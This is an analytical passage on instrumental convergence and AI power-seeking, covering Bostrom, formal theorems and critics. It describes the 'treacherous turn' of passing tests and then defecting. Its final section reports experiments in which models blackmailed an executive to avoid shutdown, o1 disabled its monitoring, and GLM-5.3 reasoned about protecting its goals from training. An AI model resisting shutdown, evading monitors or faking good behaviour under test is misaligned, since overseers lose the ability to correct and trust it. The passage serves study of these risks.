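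He also considered an agent that discounts the future heavily. Such an agent can still have reason to keep expanding, even though distant gains are worth almost nothing to it now, because it discounts the resources it will spend later by a similar amount. Suppose a future probe would use 1 unit of resources and bring in 3 soon afterwards. If the agent values everything at that date at a thousandth of its present worth, it compares a loss of 0.001 with a gain of about 0.003, so the probe is still worth sending.

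Bostrom's most extreme case, given in a footnote, is an agent whose only final goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check that there are 32 and that they all meet the specifications, and then check again. Each check would be less useful than the one before, but an agent that maximises expected utility would keep checking as long as no other action had higher expected utility.

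In this invented example, the agent's utility is 1 if it has made 32 good paperclips and 0 otherwise, and it starts out 99% confident that it has succeeded. Each check catches 90% of any remaining errors, which the agent then corrects. The first check raises the probability of success from 0.99 to 0.999, a gain of 0.009. The second adds 0.0009. If each check lowers utility by 0.001, the agent stops after one. If each lowers it by only 0.000001, the agent stops after four. It keeps checking forever only if checks don't lower utility at all, or if the reduction shrinks at least tenfold with each check, as the benefit does.

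What the agent does therefore depends on what it counts as a loss. Taking apart an inhabited planet to build better inspection equipment is no loss to this agent unless doing so endangers the paperclips, perhaps by provoking people who could destroy them. A low target does not make the agent stop, because it can never be completely certain that it has reached the target. Bostrom made the same point in chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, using a target of a million paperclips. But by this calculation, even a small penalty for using resources would outweigh the tiny benefit of further checks, so it could make the agent stop, provided that the designer can get the agent to count every use.

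Bostrom wrote that an "extremely wide range" of final goals would give a superintelligent singleton reason to acquire resources without limit. He was more cautious about other agents. Those that cannot gather and use resources easily may find expansion not worth the effort, and rivals may already hold everything within a latecomer's reach. Bostrom admitted that nobody fully understood the strategic questions facing a superintelligence that is unsure whether others exist. It might suspect that it is living in a simulation run by another superintelligence, and adjust its behaviour accordingly.

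Bostrom also warned that convergent reasons do not make an agent's behaviour easy to predict. One may be able to predict that a superintelligence will seek resources without any idea how it will do so, much as a beginner can expect to lose his queen to a grandmaster without foreseeing the moves.

### From the paper to the argument for catastrophe

Chapter 7 of *Superintelligence* keeps both theses and all five values, along with their main exceptions. In the formal statement of convergence, Bostrom replaced "many intelligent agents" with "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents". By adding "situated", he acknowledged that an agent's circumstances matter as well as its goals, but "almost any intelligent agent" still appears in the chapter. He also added the caveat that predictions could fail because a superintelligence might discover important instrumental reasons that people have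 never thought of.

In chapter 8 Bostrom combined the theses with the claim that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else and become a singleton. Danaher reconstructs the argument as follows. The first superintelligence may be able to shape the future of all life that originated on Earth. Given orthogonality, its final goals could easily be nothing like human ones. Given convergence, it would probably have reason to acquire resources without limit. Human bodies contain useful atoms, and people depend on many other local resources. So the first superintelligence could have both the power and a reason to do things that would cause human extinction.

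If the claim about timing is true, the machine would be powerful and would face none of the rivals that, by Bostrom's own account, might have made expansion impossible or not worthwhile. Without this claim, both the danger and the prediction of unlimited acquisition are less certain.

Bostrom concluded that existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, is "a plausible default outcome" of creating a superintelligence. He was less guarded in a September 2014 interview with his publisher, Oxford University Press (*Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*), where he said that most final goals would lead to humanity's destruction if an agent were capable enough to achieve them fully. Some summaries of the book state the convergence thesis more strongly than Bostrom did. An argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Nick Bostrom's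 "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, applies it to all superintelligent systems, "no matter what their final goals", and omits the exceptions that take up much of Bostrom's paper.

Bostrom argued that testing a machine before release would not reliably show whether it is friendly, because behaving well during tests is a convergent instrumental goal for friendly and unfriendly machines alike. An unfriendly machine could cooperate until people could no longer stop it. He called this change of behaviour a "treacherous turn".

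Danaher objected that, on this view, no amount of evidence could ever rule out such a turn, and people might already have built a dangerous machine without knowing it. He would have expected Bostrom to treat a long record of good behaviour as strong evidence of safety. The strength of that evidence depends on how an unfriendly machine would have behaved in the same tests. If it could recognise every test, its record would look just like a friendly machine's, and the tests would provide no evidence either way. If it would probably have misbehaved at some point, a long record of good behaviour is reassuring.

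### Would a machine bargain away its goal?

Häggström (2018), a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, examined four possible weaknesses in the two theses in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*. The first was self-reference, since a superintelligence that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay superintelligent for long, as Bostrom had acknowledged. The second, raised by the physicist Max Tegmark, was that some goals stop making sense as a machine learns more about reality. An AI meant to maximise the number of souls in heaven, for example, would face this problem if it concluded that heaven does not exist. The third was whether a superintelligence might discover moral truths and act on them, and the fourth was whether humans' messy motives fit the framework at all. Häggström judged the criticisms "far from conclusive", but he thought they called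 for caution about any prediction based on the theory. He knew of no other framework for making such predictions.

Häggström then worked with the economist James Miller and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy on the exception for bargaining. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström 2020), they distinguished two versions of Bostrom's first thesis. The strong version holds that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal in every environment. The weak version holds only that each such combination is possible in some environment. They challenged the strong version with cases of bargaining in which how an AI changes its goal would probably depend on how intelligent it is.

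An agent can sometimes serve its current goal by changing it, because other agents may respond to the goal itself. Otherwise, the agent could keep its old goal and act as the new one would require. Suppose an AI gains 10 units of utility if a woman named Alice cooperates, and it promises her a reward that would reduce its gain by 3. Once she has cooperated, the AI does better by withholding the reward, since 10 is more than 7. Alice foresees this and refuses, so the AI gets nothing. Now suppose the AI first adds a penalty of 5 for broken promises to its utility function, and Alice can see that it has done so. Breaking the promise would then leave it with 5 instead of 7, so it will give her the reward. Alice cooperates, and the AI ends up with 7 by its original utility function.

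This partly answers Danaher's suspicion about masks. Miller and colleagues agreed that the AI would rather fake the change if it could. But other agents know this too, and will look for evidence that is hard to fake.

A real change of goal can go badly for the agent that makes it. In one example, a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance, and each changes its goal to value both products equally. A more powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Under their shared goal, enough extra thumbtacks would make up for a universe without paperclips, so they agree. In two steps that each seemed reasonable at the time, the former paperclip maximizer has agreed to rid the universe of paperclips. It could have protected itself by refusing in advance any later change that would be a loss under its original goal, but allies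 would then have had less reason to trust it.

An AI's incentive to bargain over its goal depends on how much power other agents have. An AI far more powerful than everything around it gains little by changing its goal to suit them. One that must deal with a few powerful agents will probably make some changes. Among many evenly matched rivals, where even a slight disadvantage is fatal, an AI might give up almost all of its original goal. Bostrom's case for goal-content integrity is therefore strongest for a singleton. People can demand changes only while the AI needs something from them and they can check that it has made the changes, so this exception gives them little protection. Miller and colleagues wrote that nothing in their analysis weakens the arguments about AI risk.

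Bostrom considered his underlying idea the same as Omohundro's, but the two men did not claim the same scope for it. In the abstract of *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro wrote that self-improvement will lead "almost all systems" to protect their utility functions. Bostrom usually wrote of what is likely:

| Text | Systems covered | Conditions | Exceptions | Strength of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
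| Omohundro, *The Basic AI Drives* | Sufficiently advanced AI of any design | Nobody has explicitly counteracted the drives | Self-referring utility functions, storage costs, commitments | Drives "will be present"; "almost all systems" protect their goals |
| Bostrom, *The Superintelligent Will* | Intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals, above all a superintelligent singleton | The agent recognises the benefit and finds it worth the cost | Short-term goals, bargaining, expert advice, high costs, rivals who hold the resources | "Likely", for "many" agents in the thesis and "almost any" in its introduction |
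| Bostrom, *Superintelligence*, chapter 7 | "A broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents" | Recognition and cost, as in 2012; unknown instrumental reasons may also affect behaviour | Largely those of 2012 | "Likely", with "almost any" still in the introduction |

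## Later tests of how general the incentive is, 2016–2026

Since 2016, several researchers have replaced Bostrom's phrase "a wide range of final goals" with mathematical models that specify which goals and situations they cover. In some models, the researchers describe a world and show when an agent in it would take resources. In others, they give the agent a random goal and calculate what it would probably choose.

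### A world divided into regions

The model that Omohundro welcomed came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) divides the universe into regions. At each step, the agent splits its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. Its options in a region depend on the resources it puts there, and its actions may use up resources or produce more. The agent picks the plan with the highest total utility, summed over the utilities it assigns to each region's final state.

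Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, perhaps the one where people live. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for that region that replaces whatever resources it uses and produces extra, as solar panels eventually return more energy than it took to make them. If a cheap lunch is compatible with one of the agent's best plans, at least one best plan takes resources from the region. If the extra resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan takes them.

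Another theorem covers an agent that cares a little about the region. If the most it could lose there is 5 units of utility, it will still take the region's resources when they are worth more than 5 units elsewhere. Similarly, the chess robot's penalty for blocking its operator worked only if it outweighed what the robot gained by blocking.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrated this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a digit to gain one unit of energy, or use a unit to flip a digit. It wants as many 1s as possible, but it may care about some regions more than others. If it doesn't care about a region at all, it burns every digit there, or all but one, as long as there are enough 0s elsewhere to flip. If it does care, it still leaves at most one 0 and flips or burns the rest. In either case, anyone who lived there and liked the original pattern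 would lose it.

The model also weakens two arguments that a powerful AI would leave people alone. Space contains far more resources than the Earth, but the agent can take both, and it spares the Earth only if stripping it would use more resources than it yields. The agent also trades with people only while trade brings in more than taking what they have, which limits Waser's argument that cooperation is in an AI's interest.

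These results rest on the strong assumptions that the agent foresees the consequences of every plan and that extra resources never harm it. They also assume that the agent stands outside the world it acts on, so the model can represent its death or an increase in its intelligence only crudely. The theorems therefore support Omohundro's claim about resources better than his claim about survival. They don't show how many goals meet their conditions.

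### Drawing goals at random

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied agents that collect rewards as they move from state to state. They proved that if one action opens up all the kinds of future that another does, and more, most reward functions (ways of assigning rewards to states) favour the first action. Most later theorems extend this result. It implies that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, because an agent that has been switched off has only one future.

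For example, suppose one action leads to outcome A and another lets the agent choose between B and C. If the three outcomes have random utilities and none is favoured, each is equally likely to be the best, so the second action is best two times in three. If the second action offered nine outcomes instead of two, it would be best nine times in ten.

The two-thirds figure describes a tendency across possible goals. An agent that wants A will always take the first action, so anyone who knows that it wants A can ignore the figure. The tendency also weakens if keeping the choice open reduces utility. If each outcome's utility is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and keeping the choice open reduces it by 0.2, the second action is best only about 47% of the time.

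An action that leads to more power isn't always more likely to be the best one. Turner and colleagues measured power roughly as how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over possible goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a small environment in which one action leads to a position with power 3/4 and another to a position with power 2/3. The second action leads to less power but is best for two thirds of random reward functions.

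### Weaker biases than Bostrom's list

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow asked which of Bostrom's five convergent values a superintelligence with random desires would favour. He assumed that no outcome is more likely than another to satisfy it, and that knowing how much it likes one outcome tells us nothing about how much it likes the others. He also let it care about its actions themselves, not just their results. For example, a machine that wants to calculate digits of pi might not want to stop calculating to turn people into computers.

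In a single choice between two actions, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one action is to seize resources and the other is to leave them alone. Gallow found biases only when the agent has more than two options or makes a series of choices.

One bias favours actions that leave less to chance. An action with many possible results is worth their average, which is seldom extreme, so it is less often the best option than an action with one certain result, which may be very good or very bad. Gallow saw no reason to think that this bias favours gathering resources. It might even count against cognitive enhancement, because an agent may not be able to predict what it will do once it is more intelligent.

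He found more support for goal-content integrity. Suppose an agent knows that it will choose outcome A if it changes its desires, but can choose either A or B if it keeps them. Even if it cares about the change itself, it is more likely to keep its desires, because it can then pick the better of the two outcomes. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute this part of Bostrom's list in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

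The agent also tends to favour actions that lead to more choices later, but this is different from favouring survival. Gallow imagined giving it a choice between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it plays and survives, it gets the same choice again. Because playing leads to more choices, an agent that settles on a plan in advance and sticks to it is much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

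Even where a bias exists, it may be small. Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is still very unlikely to say either. Gallow concluded that these biases at best weakly support Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

Gallow's assumption of independence doesn't fit goals like that of the paperclip maximizer, which ranks outcomes by a single feature. If we know that it likes a world with a million paperclips, we can infer that it would prefer one with two million, but Gallow's assumption rules out such inferences. Resources might be much more useful for such orderly goals than for a random list of likes and dislikes, but showing this requires some knowledge of which goals real systems will have.

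### When is power worth having?

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, did not assume independence. He noted that the founding papers by Omohundro and Bostrom make little explicit use of the concept of power, although it covers much of what they discuss. Survival, resources, information and intelligence all increase an agent's ability to influence what happens.

Tarsney's agent faces a series of choices and chance events that ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. Each plan assigns a probability to each outcome, and an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of these probability distributions. Tarsney assumed that the agent maximises expected utility, though he doubted the argument that it must do so to avoid exploitation. He also assumed that its goal is random in a broad sense. No outcome gets special treatment, no pattern of preferences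 is ruled out in advance, and the agent prefers some outcomes to others.

He then defined three strengths of convergence. A feature of options is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose an option with more of it, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if the agent is practically certain to. The result must hold for every way of drawing goals that meets his conditions. Whether power passes depends on what it means for one option to give more power than another:

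| What the more powerful option offers | Convergence |
|---|---|
| Everything the other offers, and more | Strict |
| An improvement on the other in every direction, whatever the agent wants | Absolute |
| Everything the other offers once some outcomes trade places, and more | Weak only |
| An improvement in every direction once some outcomes trade places | Strict |

The result is weak because extra options may not differ in a useful way. In one of Tarsney's examples, the first choice leads to a single gamble that makes outcome 1 more likely than outcome 2. The second choice offers two gambles, but both make outcome 2 more likely than outcome 1. Outcome 3 has the same probability in all three gambles. An agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 makes the first choice, and an agent with the opposite preference makes the second, so agents are no more likely to make the choice that gives them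 more options.

The stronger results support several familiar claims. A living agent can usually get the same result as a dead one by choosing to do nothing, so survival gives it at least as much power and normally more. Free information never reduces an agent's options, as in the standard models Bostrom discussed. Tarsney thought the case for money, energy and computing power more tenuous, since it assumes that they help with any goal. An agent will also give something up or take some risk to gain power when more power would improve its prospects whatever it wants.

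But real choices usually involve trade-offs, in which each option makes some things possible and rules out others. Tarsney proved that no measure of power can both rank every pair of options and predict what random agents would choose.

His proof works for any number of outcomes greater than two. With ten outcomes, a "veto" lets the agent rule out one and gives the other nine equal chances. A "boost" lets it choose one outcome to get a probability of 3/12, while the other nine get 1/12 each.

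| The agent's goal | Expected utility of the veto | Expected utility of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid one bad outcome; all others are worth 1 | 1 | 11/12 |
| Get one good outcome; all others are worth 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

Most agents will choose the veto if most are easy to please, and the boost if most are hard to please. Neither case favours any particular outcome, because the special one could be any of the ten. So an observer who knows nothing about the agents' goals cannot tell which option gives more of the power they will want. Any complete ranking will make the wrong prediction for some population of agents.

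This problem largely disappears when an agent can get near-absolute power, meaning it can bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. The agent that wants to avoid one outcome and the agent that wants to get one outcome can then both achieve nearly everything they want. Tarsney concluded that most expected-utility maximisers would find such power tempting unless they already had very good prospects or would have to give up a great deal to get it. Instrumental convergence may be little help in predicting what an AI will do if it has many strong rivals and none of them can hope for that much control. Bostrom similarly made his firmest predictions about a singleton.

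Power in this sense need not come at anyone else's expense. Tarsney described friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any topping another suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Seeking power is more likely to mean taking it from others when people want different things and won't give way.

### From useful to catastrophic

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) asked how much instrumental convergence the argument for catastrophe needs, and distinguished three claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that these agents would be likely to pursue them to the point where success would permanently and catastrophically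 disempower humanity.

Showing that power is useful to an AI doesn't show that the AI would disempower humanity to get it. Most people want a salary, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to take over the world. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

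One defence of the catastrophic claim is that people will build misaligned AIs, whose goals differ from what people want. Thorstad replied that many such differences would be harmless. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but would not take over the world for that reason. The defence works only if the AI gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or values something else enough to outweigh it. He acknowledged that training can produce the wrong goals, as when a simple game-playing agent learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. But he expected such errors to become rarer and less serious as systems grow more capable and train on a broader range of material.

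As evidence, he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence about current AI agents, because the model is old and a chat answer does not show how a system would act when it has tools and a task to finish.

Thorstad also challenged the argument from Turner and colleagues' theorems, which treat shutdown as a single state. He imagined replacing that state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where an agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Defenders of the argument could accept this, but then designers would have an easy way to make AIs harmless. Defenders could instead say that a sophisticated agent would see all the states in Dreamland as much the same, but then we could learn little from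 counting states about whether the agent would resist shutdown.

His last objection was that real goals do not come from shuffling rewards at random. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Being able to swap the two numbers doesn't mean he could easily have grown up with the opposite values. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible actions would create many more bad sets of values without making him more likely to hold one.

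Defenders can accept that convergence does not establish the catastrophic claim by itself. Their best reply is to add the premise that training could produce at least one very powerful agent with too little concern for people. Thorstad's reasons for not robbing a bank would not restrain such an agent, and convergence would explain why many different mistakes in its goals could lead to the same danger. A record of cooperation would not show that an AI is safe, because, as Bostrom argued, it may cooperate only while doing so serves its goal. Tarsney added that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about, so defenders do not need to show that nearly all agents would.

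This reply is good, but it makes the argument depend on what training produces, which neither the theorems nor the fact that most people are law-abiding can show.

### Evidence from current models

Much of the experimental evidence comes from scenarios that researchers designed to provoke bad behaviour. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, reviews a 2025 study in which Anthropic gave 16 models a business task and access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and several models threatened to reveal the affair. Blackmail served the assigned goal, so this looks like means-ends reasoning. But Anthropic later reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training Claude on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AIs, which suggests that learned imitation also plays a part.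 In an earlier test, OpenAI's o1 tried to disable its monitoring in about 5% of runs when strongly instructed to pursue a goal and in under 1% otherwise. This shows that o1 could reason from ends to means, but the instructions may have left it unclear whether the goal took priority over oversight. Other researchers have found that clearer instructions reduce resistance to shutdown without always eliminating it, so ambiguity probably explains only some of that resistance.

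A more recent finding came from tests that were not designed to provoke the behaviour. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, reviewed transcripts from Apollo Research's standard evaluations of the language model GLM-5.3. In tasks that mentioned neither training nor future models, it occasionally reasoned that a bad action now might be reinforced and become more likely later, and factored this into its decision. This means-ends reasoning resembles Bostrom's goal-content integrity. It may also be a learned habit, since Højmark and Newman's best guess is that it developed from reward-seeking and elaborate reasoning about the training process during reinforcement learning. Ambiguous instructions are a less likely explanation, because nothing in the tasks raised the subject. GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that its developers wanted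 the goals it was protecting, but a model could use the same reasoning to protect goals they did not want.
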